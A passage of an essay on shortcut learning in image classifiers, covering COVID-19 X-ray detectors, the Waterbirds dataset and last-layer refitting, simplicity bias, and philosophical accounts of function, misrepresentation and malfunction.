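The researchers then tested the network on 110 later patients from the other hospital, where everyone was X-rayed in bed, so the patient's position couldn't have helped. The AUC was again 0.81. The network caught 80% of the infected patients and cleared 81% of the others. Two radiologists who read the same images each caught 64% of the infected patients, and cleared 78% and 86% of the others. The test was small, but it suggests that a network can learn real signs of COVID-19 when the data don't offer a shortcut.

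The results were more modest in larger data from one hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a network whose AUC was 0.76 on patients at the University of Chicago's hospital but only 0.67 on a second group there. Training the network further on some of the new patients raised this to 0.70, while redoing its last stage of training on them alone gave 0.61. They also retrained the original network on 200 random divisions of its training patients. The AUC on the original test patients then ranged from 0.66 to 0.73, so the original 0.76 was probably due in part to a lucky division.

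Reviewers have strongly criticised the early studies. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020) found 2,212 studies of COVID-19 using X-rays and CT scans, kept 61 after screening for quality, and judged that none of their models had potential clinical use. In *Biases associated with database structure for COVID-19 detection in X-ray images* (2023), Arias-Garzón, Tabares-Soto and colleagues examined 19 datasets and criticised careless mixing of data sources.

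Better-curated datasets do seem to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast separated infected from uninfected patients in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of those three came from the Valencian image bank that supplied infected patients for the Spanish experiments. The problem in those experiments may therefore have come from pairing two collections, though this test looked only for particular cues.

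### Can a feature be for detecting a collection?

The source of an X-ray was correlated with the diagnosis nearly as perfectly as snow was with wolves, but nobody had planned this correlation. The X-rays also probably contained signs of the disease that the networks could use, since the generator could make lungs look infected and the heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs. The wolf classifier had little besides pale patches to use.

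It is fairly easy to assign functions to individual features. A feature that responds to a letter in the corner of the X-ray gained its weight by doing so, like the position feature in the stars and moons network. It is harder to say whether any feature could have the function of detecting which collection an X-ray came from.

On Neander's account, a signal is about something that causes it. An X-ray exists before anyone adds it to a collection, so being in the collection can't have caused the shape of the letter in its corner. The causes are earlier events, such as a technician at the NIH hospital using that hospital's markers, or someone cropping the image from a journal page. On this account, the classifier's features could be for detecting a style of marker or a kind of cropping, but not for detecting the collection.

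On Millikan's account, if the signal's consumer is the rest of the network, success means matching the label. In the ruler, hospital and drain cases, the label came from a biopsy or a radiologist's report on that patient. Nobody examined the NIH patients for COVID-19. The researchers labelled all of those patients' X-rays negative because they came from the NIH collection, so the collection determined the label rather than merely correlating with it. A signal the network uses to match that label could therefore mean "from the NIH collection".

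On a selected-effect account, a feature can have the function of detecting something that no patient will ever bring to a clinic, though this may seem odd. Similarly, a scanner programmed to recognise tickets for one concert still has that function after the concert ends.

The source of an X-ray is sometimes medically relevant. Ben Ahmed and colleagues point out that a hospital might use one X-ray machine only for its COVID-19 ward. A network that recognised this machine would be using a real link to COVID-19 in that hospital. But the link would only reflect the staff's earlier decision to put a patient in that ward, just as a ruler beside a mole reflects a doctor's earlier decision to measure it.

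### What connects such a classifier to the disease

Even a network that relied entirely on the source of the X-ray would be connected to COVID-19 through its training labels, as well as through its makers' intention. Cohen's positive images were included because doctors had diagnosed those patients with COVID-19, and the NIH images were safe to call negative because NIH had published them in 2017, before the disease appeared.

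Dretske's strict notion of indication requires certainty. Within the training data, looking like an NIH image guarantees that a patient didn't have COVID-19, while clear lungs don't, because some infected people have them. The source feature is therefore the better indicator in the training data, but it doesn't indicate whether a patient at a hospital in 2020 has COVID-19. To apply Dretske's account, we need a way to decide which circumstances are relevant, and the makers' purpose is the obvious reason to choose the hospital.

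Doctors' success in using the networks can't provide the connection either. DeGrave says in Imaging Technology News that clinical use of these models is probably "rare or nonexistent". At least one, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it isn't clear whether anyone used it to treat patients. The people who acted on the scores were mostly researchers comparing AUCs, and a network could get a high AUC without recognising an infected lung.

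The actual networks probably had some features that responded to the lungs, and so had some connection to the disease. But those features don't show that the networks as a whole were for detecting COVID-19. Suppose one team wants to detect COVID-19 and trains a network on positive images from Cohen's repository and negative ones from NIH. Another team wants to sort a mixed archive by collection and trains on the same images, labeled 1 for Cohen's repository and 0 for NIH. If both teams start from the same random weights and use the images in the same order, every update is identical and they end up with the same network.

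On a selected-effect account, the features of the two networks have the same functions because they have the same history of selection. We can say that one network is for detecting COVID-19 and the other is for sorting files only if we appeal to their makers' purposes. That seems a fair description of what each team wanted, but the two networks would perform identically in a hospital, where nobody would expect the file sorter to find infected patients.

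## Waterbirds: networks that learn both the cue and the target

In the COVID-19 studies, nobody could tell how much of a network's score came from the lungs, because the diagnosis and the source of the X-ray went together throughout the data. Researchers at Stanford assembled every picture in the Waterbirds dataset themselves, so they could put any bird on any background. Experiments with the dataset show that the background can cause a network to misclassify a bird even when the network's features contain the information needed to recognise it.

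### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of oceans, lakes and forests. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water backgrounds and 95% of landbirds on land backgrounds.

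| Bird | Background | Training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 3,498 |
| Landbird | Water | 184 |
| Waterbird | Water | 1,057 |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 |

The sizes of the three larger groups come from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). The paper assigns these sizes to the wrong groups, but the 95% rule shows which size belongs to which group.

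In the test set, half the birds of each type are on land and half are on water. Sagawa and colleagues report accuracy in the worst of the four bird-background groups, and an average that weights each group by its share of the training set. A rule that used only the background would score 95% on average and 0% in the worst group. A network trained in the usual way scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. It was clearly using the bird as well, but its average alone would not have distinguished it from the background-only rule.

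The same network classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. A large network can fit a few dozen exceptions one by one without learning a rule that works for new exceptions.

### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko and her co-authors wanted to know whether the fault was in the network's features or in how it used them. Their network, a ResNet-50, turns each picture into 2,048 numbers, and its last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The last layer is therefore a logistic regression, like the one that Ribeiro's group trained on Inception's features. They replaced only that layer:

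1. Train the whole network on the 4,795 pictures in the usual way.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze everything below it, so that a given picture always produces the same 2,048 numbers.
3. From a separate set of pictures, take all of the smallest group and an equal number from each of the others. This gives about 500 pictures in which the background doesn't help to predict the bird.
4. Fit a new last layer to these pictures, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
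5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random choices, and average the weights.

Refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, presumably because the background had been helping with the pictures where it matched the bird. Worst-group accuracy before refitting depends heavily on the details of training. Sagawa's team got 60.0% from the same kind of network. One of Kirichenko's networks, trained with a stronger penalty on large weights, started at only 24.1%, and refitting still raised its worst-group accuracy to 88.0%.

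The 500 balanced pictures alone could not have taught a network to recognise birds. When the researchers retrained every layer from scratch on them, worst-group accuracy was 35.6%, so the features must already have contained information about the birds.

In another experiment that supports this, the researchers varied how often the background matched the bird in training, then tested each network on ordinary pictures and on the same birds against plain grey.

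| Matching backgrounds in training | Worst group, ordinary pictures | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even a network that had never seen a mismatched picture recognised birds on grey about as well as one trained on balanced data.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for a picture, before conversion to a probability, was close to the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone. The background can therefore outweigh a good bird feature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that water adds 2 to the "waterbird" score and land subtracts 2, while a clearly visible gull adds 5 and a half-hidden one adds 1. The network answers "waterbird" if the score is above 0, so it misclassifies a half-hidden gull on land, which scores −1. If refitting reduces the background's contribution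 from 2 to 0.5, the same picture scores 0.5 and the network classifies it correctly.

| Gull | On water | On grey | On land | On land, after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly visible | 7 | 5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Half hidden | 3 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

The network misclassifies only the half-hidden gull on land, and refitting its last layer corrects that error. The original network did use the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight. When 95% of the training images had matching backgrounds, it was still right about three-quarters of the time in its worst group, where a classifier that used only the background would always be wrong.

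### Where the bird feature came from

As is usual with Waterbirds, the researchers started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs whose categories include dozens of kinds of bird. They also tried leaving out each stage of training.

| Features learned from | Last layer | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then Waterbirds | Original | 74.9% |
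| ImageNet, then Waterbirds | Refitted | 92.9% |
| ImageNet only | Refitted | 88.7% |
| Waterbirds only | Original | 6.9% |
| Waterbirds only | Refitted | 53.9% |

The networks' ability to recognise birds came mostly from pretraining on ImageNet. Features learned from Waterbirds alone did little better than guessing, even after refitting. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that networks learn the target even when they seem to rely on the cue, but on this dataset the networks mostly kept features they had learned in pretraining.

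Their conclusion holds up better on CelebA, a much larger collection of celebrity photographs in which very few of the blond people are men. A network trained from scratch to recognise blond hair had a worst-group accuracy of 39.8%, and refitting the last layer raised it to 85.0%. Refitted ImageNet features reached only 73.1%. So training on this task produced features for hair colour, but the last layer used them badly.

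The researchers also trained small networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to recognise in the bottom half. When the top digit predicted the label perfectly, the networks had 0% accuracy in the worst group, where the halves disagreed. Refitting still recovered the bottom half well if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck.

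This is weaker evidence of learning than it seems. The researchers trained other networks on only the top halves, then refitted their last layers on the whole pictures. These networks also got about 92% for digits and clothing, although their original training had not rewarded recognising a bottom half. Training on both halves did clearly better only for digits, at 99%. But when 1% or 5% of the training pictures broke the pattern, the networks' features contained more information about the bottom half than this comparison can explain.

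### Which cue a network prefers

When several cues predict the label, networks usually favour whichever is easiest to extract. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated pictures of shapes that varied in colour and texture. In networks with random weights, a simple classifier could decode colour from the features most easily, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on pictures in which two of these properties each predicted the label perfectly. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, and the less favoured property sometimes became harder to decode from the features than it had been before training.

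Networks may even rely more on an easy cue than on a harder one that predicts the label better. In another experiment, the inputs were strings of 32 binary digits. Half of each string contained a property that a single layer can compute, and the other half contained one that requires several layers. The harder property matched the label 90% of the time and the easier one only 80%, but the networks still relied more on the easier one.

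*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines one cue as simpler than another if the best possible boundary between the two classes using that cue needs fewer straight pieces. For example, a single cut on colour separates white swans from most bears, though not from polar bears. Separating them by shape takes a more complicated boundary but makes almost no mistakes.

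They trained networks on 50,000 pictures that each had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. Either half alone predicted the label perfectly. To find out which half the networks used, they shuffled one half at a time among the pictures. Shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles made no difference. In their artificial datasets, networks relied only on the simplest cue even when the more complex ones were better predictors. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later rigorously established this bias toward simple cues for networks with one hidden layer.

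The bias is less absolute in most real data than these experiments suggest, because the correlation has exceptions. Shah's team tested the digit pictures only with a perfect correlation, and Kirichenko's results with pictures made of two halves show that a few exceptions are often enough for a network to learn the harder cue as well.

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) gave networks several equally predictive cues and found that the networks tended to use simple ones, such as colour. They suggest that this preference arises because far more settings of the weights solve the task with a simple cue than with a complex one, so training is more likely to reach a solution that uses a simple cue.

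The bird can sometimes be the easier cue. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the Waterbirds task, so that the networks had to identify the background and the bird was only correlated with it. Worst-group accuracy rose from 77.4% to 93.1% when the researchers removed the birds, so the networks had been using the birds as a shortcut.

When the researchers also removed every mismatched training picture, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on this reversed task and 38.4% on the original. Without mismatches, the two tasks have the same pictures and labels, like the COVID-19 detector and the file sorter, so the networks should have differed only by chance. A network that always followed the background would have scored about 100% on one task and 0% on the other. These networks evidently sometimes followed the bird and sometimes the background.

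### How well repairs work

Refitting and most other repairs require pictures labelled with both the cue and the target. Sagawa and colleagues used such labels in group DRO, a method that trains the network to reduce the highest group loss instead of the average loss. With ordinary settings, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds only from 60.0% to 76.9%, because a large network can fit all the training pictures and leave almost no loss in any group. With a strong penalty on large weights, which stopped the network from memorising, group DRO reached 84.6%, while ordinary training fell to 21.3%.

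In Kirichenko's comparison, group DRO scores 91.4%, close to the 92.9% for refitting. A much cruder method, which discards training pictures at random until the four groups are the same size, scores 89.1%. That method leaves only 224 pictures on Waterbirds, which again suggests how much the networks depend on ImageNet pretraining.

Refitting a network's last layer can't supply information that its features lack. When shown pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, a network trained on ImageNet classified 21.4% of them by shape. Refitting its last layer on pictures with misleading textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on such pictures raised it to 81.4%.

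If nobody has labelled the spurious cue, developers can try to weaken its correlation with the target by choosing which pictures to train on. Pictures with mismatched backgrounds are hard for a network that relies on backgrounds, so a subset of hard pictures should contain a higher proportion of them. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on ten datasets, including Waterbirds, in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*. Choosing hard pictures sometimes weakened the correlation, but networks trained on the less biased subsets were not reliably better on their worst group. Average accuracy was also misleading for small random subsets of Waterbirds, because it stayed high as worst-group accuracy fell.

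Müller and Berens compared repairs on handwritten digits, chest X-rays and retinal scans. In the X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the correlate was the patient's sex. The retinal scans had an artificial correlate. One family of methods divides a network's features into two sets, one for predicting the disease and one for predicting the correlate, and adds a penalty to the loss if the two sets are statistically related. The best results came from combining this separation with rebalancing, which repeats the rare combinations of disease and correlate. This worked better than rebalancing alone and took a similar amount of computation. Müller and Berens also found differences in features that didn't appear in the networks' accuracy, so a good score after a repair doesn't show how the network now represents the correlate.

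Balancing the data may not be enough either. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that a network's preference for simple solutions can widen performance gaps between groups even in balanced data with no obvious shortcut, if one group is more complex for the network than another.

### A feature, the layer that reads it and the whole classifier

Geirhos and colleagues treat a shortcut as a decision rule, and only a whole network has a decision rule. The refitted Waterbirds network has the same features as the original but a different rule. The original learned features for both the bird and the background, so the claim that it "learned the background instead of the bird" is wrong about its features and only partly right about its answers. A feature, the last layer and the whole classifier can also have different functions.

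Imagine a bird feature to which the last layer gives almost no weight. Training on Waterbirds can change this feature only through that weight. For one picture, it pushes the feature's activity in proportion to

(y − p) × w

where y is the label (1 for a waterbird), p is the score, and w is the last layer's weight for the feature. For a waterbird with a score of 0.3, the push is 1.4 if w is 2, but only 0.014 if w is 0.02. Gradient descent therefore leaves a feature that the last layer barely reads almost unchanged, whether or not it responds to birds.

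On a selected-effect account, training on Waterbirds gives this feature no function. Any function it has came from ImageNet, where responding to beaks or plumage helped to identify species. But if only recent selection counts, the feature may have lost that function, like the eyes of a blind cave fish. It isn't clear how much training the feature would have to go through without contributing before it lost the function.

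On Cummins's account, the feature has no function while it contributes nothing to the classifier's answers, and gains one when someone refits the last layer, even though the feature itself has not changed. An engineer needs to know this to explain the classifier's accuracy, but it is a strange thing to say about what the feature is for. Millikan's account gives a similar result, because it requires a signal to have a consumer, and the last layer hardly uses this one before the refit.

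The real network trained with 95% matching backgrounds did use the bird feature, since it often recognised birds on the wrong background. The feature can therefore have a function there under all these accounts. The halved pictures are closer to a pure case of an unused feature, because networks relied only on the top digit.

Refitting the last layer on balanced pictures doesn't change how the background feature responds to any picture, so the feature's history of selection is also unchanged. On a selected-effect account, its function should still be to detect water or forest, just as the sensor in a smoke alarm is still for detecting smoke after someone disconnects the siren. The last layer does have a new history, because only the bird predicted the label in the balanced pictures.

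The new last layer might even use the background feature in a different way. Suppose feature B is 1 for a water background and −1 for a land background, while feature A is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, plus half of B. A positive total means "waterbird".

| Picture | A | B | Original total: A + B | Refitted total: A − ½B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
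| Waterbird on land | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Landbird on water | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Landbird on land | −1.5 | −1 | −2.5 | −1 |

Feature B detects the background in both networks, but on Cummins's account its function changes. In the original network, it pushes the output toward the wrong class for mismatched birds. After refitting, it removes the background's influence on feature A. Kirichenko and colleagues don't report whether any refitted layer uses a feature this way, and their penalty may have caused the layer to drop such features instead.

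The intended function of the classifier as a whole has stayed the same throughout. Sagawa's team arranged the pictures so that ordinary training would do badly, much as Ribeiro's group did with the huskies, but they wanted networks that could recognise the birds anyway. Developers also select between whole networks. Choosing the network with the highest worst-group accuracy selects for success with birds on mismatched backgrounds, even if each network's training mostly rewarded success with birds on matching ones.

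### Does training select for simple cues?

In Hermann and Lampinen's experiment, networks preferred colour over shape, and colour was also easier than shape to read from networks that had seen no labels. Training on the labels therefore can't have created that order, which came from the architecture, the random starting weights and the pictures.

But training did create the networks' reliance on colour, just as it created the stars and moons network's reliance on position. A network uses colour because colour predicts the labels, and it uses colour rather than an equally predictive shape because of the bias. Similarly, in evolution, selection can only favour variants that arise, and some arise much more easily than others.

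Gradient descent seems to select for ease of learning, because simplicity makes a difference to which features grow, and that is what Sober means by selection *for* a property. In the wolf calculation, the muzzle feature stopped growing after the snow feature had removed most of the loss. A cue that is easy to learn could stop other features from growing in the same way if the network learns it first. But this doesn't give any feature the function of being easy to learn, because a function is something a feature does. If a bird is red because red pigment is easy to make, that ease helps to explain the colour, but the colour's function might be to attract mates.

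Developers can also build a preference for simpler solutions into the loss by penalising large weights. The penalty isn't specific to backgrounds, but when it is strong, the weights needed to fit 56 waterbirds on land can add more to the loss than fitting those images removes. In that case, the network's failure to learn the exceptions is partly a result of the loss its developers chose.

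## Is a classifier that follows a shortcut broken, mistaken or working as trained?

Ribeiro's classifier labels a photograph of a husky on snow "wolf". His group wanted that result, so it wasn't a failure for them. But suppose a company had chosen the same 20 training photographs in good faith and sold the resulting classifier for telling wolves from huskies. A customer who photographed a husky on snow would also get the label "wolf".

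If the feature behind this answer means "wolf", it is false, because the animal is a husky. If the feature means "snow", it is accurate, and the error is in the step that maps snow to the label "wolf". If the company's intentions determine the classifier's function, the product has failed at its job, whatever the feature means. The second and third verdicts can both be true, since a feature can be right about snow inside a product that is bad at identifying wolves.

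### Misrepresenting and malfunctioning

A thermometer with a cracked tube is broken. An intact thermometer in direct sunlight still works, but anyone who takes its reading as the air temperature will be wrong.

Karen Neander examined this difference in *Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning* (1995). On her definition, a part of an organism malfunctions when it can't do what selection favoured it for doing. Most parts do one thing by doing another. For example, a frog's cells help it survive by helping it eat, which they do by responding to small dark moving things. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) note in *On malfunctioning software* that Neander settled on the lowest level of description that applies to the part. The cells therefore malfunction if they stop responding to small dark moving things, but not just because the frog has swallowed a pellet. By the same reasoning, the classifier's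 snow feature would malfunction only if it stopped responding to snow.

Rubner describes three ways an inner state can misrepresent something. Damage can cause misrepresentation, as when an injured retina makes a person's "red" state respond only to green things. Unusual conditions can also cause it, as when a stereoscope makes a flat picture look deep to healthy eyes. It can also happen without damage or unusual conditions, as when a white surface under a red light looks red to a person with healthy eyes in an ordinary room.

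Nothing in the company's classifier is damaged. Whether the conditions are unusual depends on what we compare them with. The customer's picture is unusual compared with the 20 training photographs, none of which showed a husky on snow, but it is normal for a customer who owns a sled dog.

A broken classifier can also give a correct answer. Suppose a faulty memory chip sets the snow feature's weight to zero in one copy. Nothing then raises the wolf score, so the copy answers "husky" to every picture, including the husky on snow.

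Either the feature or the answer can be wrong without the other being wrong. In the table, the feature is taken to mean "snow" and the answer to be about the animal. The table also includes an invented camera fault that turns grass white.

| Photograph | Answer | Is the feature right about snow? | Is the answer right about the animal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | wolf | yes | yes |
| Husky on snow | wolf | yes | no |
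| Wolf on whitened grass | wolf | no | yes |
| Husky on whitened grass | wolf | no | no |

### Carrying information and being right

The philosopher John Haugeland thought natural selection could supply a standard for functioning properly "as an information carrier", but not for "getting things right". Mann and Pain (2021) quote him on this distinction in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*.

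Haugeland's example, which Toribio (2008) discusses in *Normativity*, is a species of bird that evolved to avoid yellow butterflies because, where it lives, most yellow ones are poisonous and most others are not. A healthy bird, in good light, rejects a rare yellow butterfly that is harmless. Haugeland held that we have no grounds for saying the bird mistook it for a poisonous one, because the bird's response can't mean anything beyond what normally sets it off. The harmless yellow butterfly corresponds closely to the husky on snow, with snow in place of yellow and wolves in place of poison. On Haugeland's view, nothing inside the classifier makes the label "wolf" a mistake.

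He also imagined that an unusual pattern of red and green stripes sets off the birds' yellow detector. He said this was a limit on the species' ability to tell colours apart, not an error by the whole species about the stripes. He would presumably say the same about a feature that responds to whitened grass as well as snow, which would remove the two errors about snow from the table.

Haugeland holds that being right requires a commitment to things having stable properties that more than one test can reveal. People can determine a butterfly's colour by eye, with an instrument or by chemical analysis of its wings, and they expect the results to agree. A zoologist who says "wolf" can check the animal's teeth or test its DNA, and take the claim back if the results contradict it. The company's classifier has only one test and cannot detect when another test contradicts it.

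Toribio disagrees about the bird. She argues that foraging sets a standard of success for its avoidance of yellow, and that a healthy bird that goes hungry because it rejected edible food has misrepresented its surroundings. She calls this "mindless misrepresentation" and compares it to falling on the stairs because of an optical illusion.

She distinguishes it from cognitive error, for which someone is answerable. Her example is a logician who knows that London is larger than Paris, has just learned that Paris is larger than St. Louis, and still asserts that St. Louis is larger than London. We can ask him for his reasons and tell him he should have done better. It would make no sense to say this to the bird or the classifier, but we could say it to the company.

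The classifier can misrepresent, even mindlessly, only if it has a task at which "wolf" fails. Before the sale, its only success was matching the labels on 20 photographs, which it did perfectly by responding to snow. But developers train classifiers to handle new pictures, so it seems fair to count the customer's photograph as part of the task. The correct label for that photograph is "husky", so "wolf" would fail.

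Mann and Pain defend Millikan's account against a similar doubt about whether biological signals can be true or false. On their reading, a signal is false when it fails to correspond to the state of affairs that its sender and receiver evolved to coordinate on. When a frog snaps at a shadow, the signal's falsity explains why the frog gets no food. In reply to Haugeland, they argue that functions can also arise from trial-and-error learning and cultural evolution, so the commitment he asks for might itself rest on functions. Their reply shows that he hasn't ruled out a functional account of being right, but it doesn't provide one.

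Mann and Pain also worry that part of the debate is only about words, since the two sides may agree about how a frog's eyes and tongue work and differ only over whether to call the signal true or false. Much the same could be said of Haugeland's bird, since whether we say it made a mistake has no effect on what it will eat.

Shortcuts are a hard case for theories that base representation on function, because the errors are regular. The classifier labels every husky on enough snow a wolf, even though it is not malfunctioning. Rubner considers it an open question whether such theories can allow for errors that are both normal and systematic.

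### Can a copy of a program malfunction?

Floridi and colleagues distinguish two ways for an artifact to malfunction. A single item dysfunctions when it does its job less reliably or less well than we can justifiably expect of its type, like a starter motor with missing teeth that sometimes fails to start the car. An item or a whole model misfunctions when it does its job but has a harmful and avoidable side effect. They cite a gas range that cooked well but scorched the floor because it lacked an adequate heat shield.

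They treat bad design separately. If every pen of one model writes poorly, no individual pen is dysfunctional, since each writes as well as a pen of that model can.

Floridi and colleagues argue that a copy of a program can't dysfunction. Suppose a programmer wants a program to multiply two numbers but writes it so that it adds them. Every copy adds equally reliably, so no copy falls short of the others. The programmer made the error. If a scratched disc corrupts a copy, Floridi and colleagues attribute the fault to the hardware.

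Much of this argument applies to the company's classifier. Every intact copy answers "wolf" to the customer's photograph, so no single copy is defective. Floridi and colleagues hold that we should judge copies of the adding program by whether they add. By the same reasoning, we should judge copies of the classifier by whether they answer "wolf" to snow, which they always do. The wrong answer also doesn't fit their notion of misfunction, because it is a failure at the main task, not a side effect.

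The design error is harder to locate in the classifier than in the programmer's code. The programmer's colleagues could have found the wrong operation by comparing the code with the specification, but nobody wrote the classifier's weights. Even if the specification, "tell wolves from huskies", is clear and the training program runs as intended, there is no written design connecting the two to check.

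The closest thing to a design is the recipe, which consists of the photographs, labels, architecture and training settings. The company's recipe is obviously flawed because all its wolf photographs show snow. Other flaws are much harder to see. Zech's group had to train extra networks on rearranged data to show that different pneumonia rates at two hospitals affected what a network learned. If "design error" covers any recipe that produces the wrong behaviour, the claim that every software failure is a design error becomes hard to refute but much less informative.

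Floridi and colleagues allow that an item can belong to several types, depending on the level at which we describe it, so we could count all networks trained from one recipe as items of one type. These networks differ because training starts from random weights, and if one turned out much worse than the rest, it would be dysfunctional in the same way as the starter motor. But a shortcut is rarely the result of one unlucky training run. With the company's photographs and early-layer features, we should expect nearly every run to produce a classifier that responds to snow, so the classifier is more like the badly designed pen.

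de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, reject the argument even for ordinary programs. They say that it presupposes that software is self-contained and fixes the behaviour of the machines that run it, and de Haas and Houkes consider this untenable for modern software and computers. They conclude that performance can vary without any hardware failure or design error.

Suppose an update to the customer's phone makes its camera brighten every photograph, so that pale grass now looks white. The classifier starts to label huskies on grass as wolves. Its weights haven't changed, no part has broken, and the camera's makers may have had good reasons for the update. It isn't obvious whether the classifier, the camera or the combination has failed. De Haas and Houkes think that such questions generally have no single clear answer.

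### The purpose on the label

Philosophers disagree about function, but under medical device law, a device's purpose is mainly what its manufacturer says it is. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 defines a device's intended purpose as "the use for which a device is intended according to the data supplied" by the manufacturer. Those data include the label, the instructions for use, sales materials and the clinical evaluation.

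The American rule on intended use refers to "the objective intent of the persons legally responsible for the labeling" of a device. This is somewhat broader than the European definition, because regulators can infer intent from a device's design or distribution, as well as from the company's claims. A company therefore can't always avoid responsibility for a use by leaving it off the label.

American rules on reporting faults also define malfunction, as a device's failure to "meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended". The specifications include every claim in the labelling. Under this definition, all copies of a program can malfunction at once, because each is compared with the manufacturer's claims and not with other copies. The definition therefore avoids the step on which Floridi and colleagues' argument depends.

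These rules don't cover wolf classifiers, but suppose the company sold its classifier under similar ones. If the label said the product tells wolves from huskies, calling a husky on snow a wolf would be a failure to perform as intended, and the company would be responsible. It couldn't defend itself by pointing out that the snow feature worked. If the label warned customers not to use the product on pictures taken in winter, a customer who did so would be using it outside its stated purpose, and the company's position would be stronger. A warning about scale bars would matter just as much for a skin cancer classifier.

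The company could also relabel the product as a snow detector that outputs "wolf" to mean snow. Its answer to the husky photograph would then be correct, though none of the network's weights had changed. The label can determine who is responsible for an answer and whether the answer counts as a failure, but not what the network responds to. A regulator who wants to know that has to test the network, for example with pictures of huskies on snow and wolves on grass.

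### Does "function" add anything to "it responds to snow"?

A sceptic could apply Egan's argument about toads to the husky photograph. On this view, once we know that pale ground raises the "wolf" score enough for the classifier to output that label, saying what the feature or the classifier is "for" doesn't help us predict anything more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think even biology doesn't need a notion of malfunction.

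The usual reply is that the sceptic's account cannot distinguish errors from correct answers. It describes a wolf labelled "wolf" and a husky labelled "wolf" in the same way, as a pale picture followed by a high score. If "wolf" meant whatever sets it off, the label could never be wrong. The same would be true of the signal that both cats and foxes set off, if it meant whatever sets it off.

Recent writers on neural networks mostly accept that error requires some standard beyond what a state responds to, but they disagree about where that standard comes from. Baker and colleagues (2026) note that computer scientists often call any internal state that carries information a representation, and that this use gives no way to identify misrepresentation. A person wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaches to the wrong side for things, yet their visual states carry as much information about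 the scene as anyone else's.

The same is true if the company swaps the words "wolf" and "husky" on the screen. Almost every right answer becomes wrong, but the features carry the same information as before.

Baker and colleagues also describe stricter notions of representation, which require it to be useful for the system's goals, be in a format the system can use, or affect what the system does. The snow feature clearly affects what the classifier does. Whether it is useful depends on whether the goal is to match the training labels or to find wolves. Baker and colleagues don't choose one notion as correct, because they think different research projects need different ones.

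A forum post, *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, argues that when an image classifier calls a raccoon a cat, we can say it misrepresents the animal only because we bring a background standard of what it should be classifying. Cappelen and Dever illustrate the problem with a hypothetical program that gives a woman called Lucie a credit score of 550. Watching the calculation doesn't tell her why the number is about her credit. The bank can only point to how it trained the program, and it admits that with other training data the same program might have evaluated political affiliation instead.

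Training also needs a standard, because the loss compares each score with a label. A high score for the husky on snow is a large error if the label is "husky" and a small one if the task is to detect snow.

Campolo's (2025) history of error in statistics and machine learning describes a shift towards a "politics of tasks", in which people use errors to refine the behaviour they want. *Why We Should Take Errors Seriously in the Age of AI* (Journal for the History of Knowledge, 2026) adds that error rates now help define how well both people and models perform. On this view, an error exists only relative to a task that someone has set.

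The sceptic can accept all of this and still object. The standard that makes "wolf" a wrong answer comes from the English word and from what the company sold the classifier to do. It doesn't require the snow feature to have a function of its own. So the reply gives us good reason to talk about the function of the whole classifier, but much weaker reason to talk about the functions of its parts.

Assigning a function to a feature might help locate the fault. If the feature is for detecting snow, it is wrong when it responds to whitened grass. When it responds to the snow behind a husky, it is correct, and the fault is in how the last layer uses it. If the feature is for detecting pale patches, it is correct in both cases. An engineer could use this distinction to decide which part of the classifier to replace. But the engineer could also refit the last layer, as Kirichenko's group did with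 Waterbirds, and see whether the classifier improves, without deciding what any feature is for.
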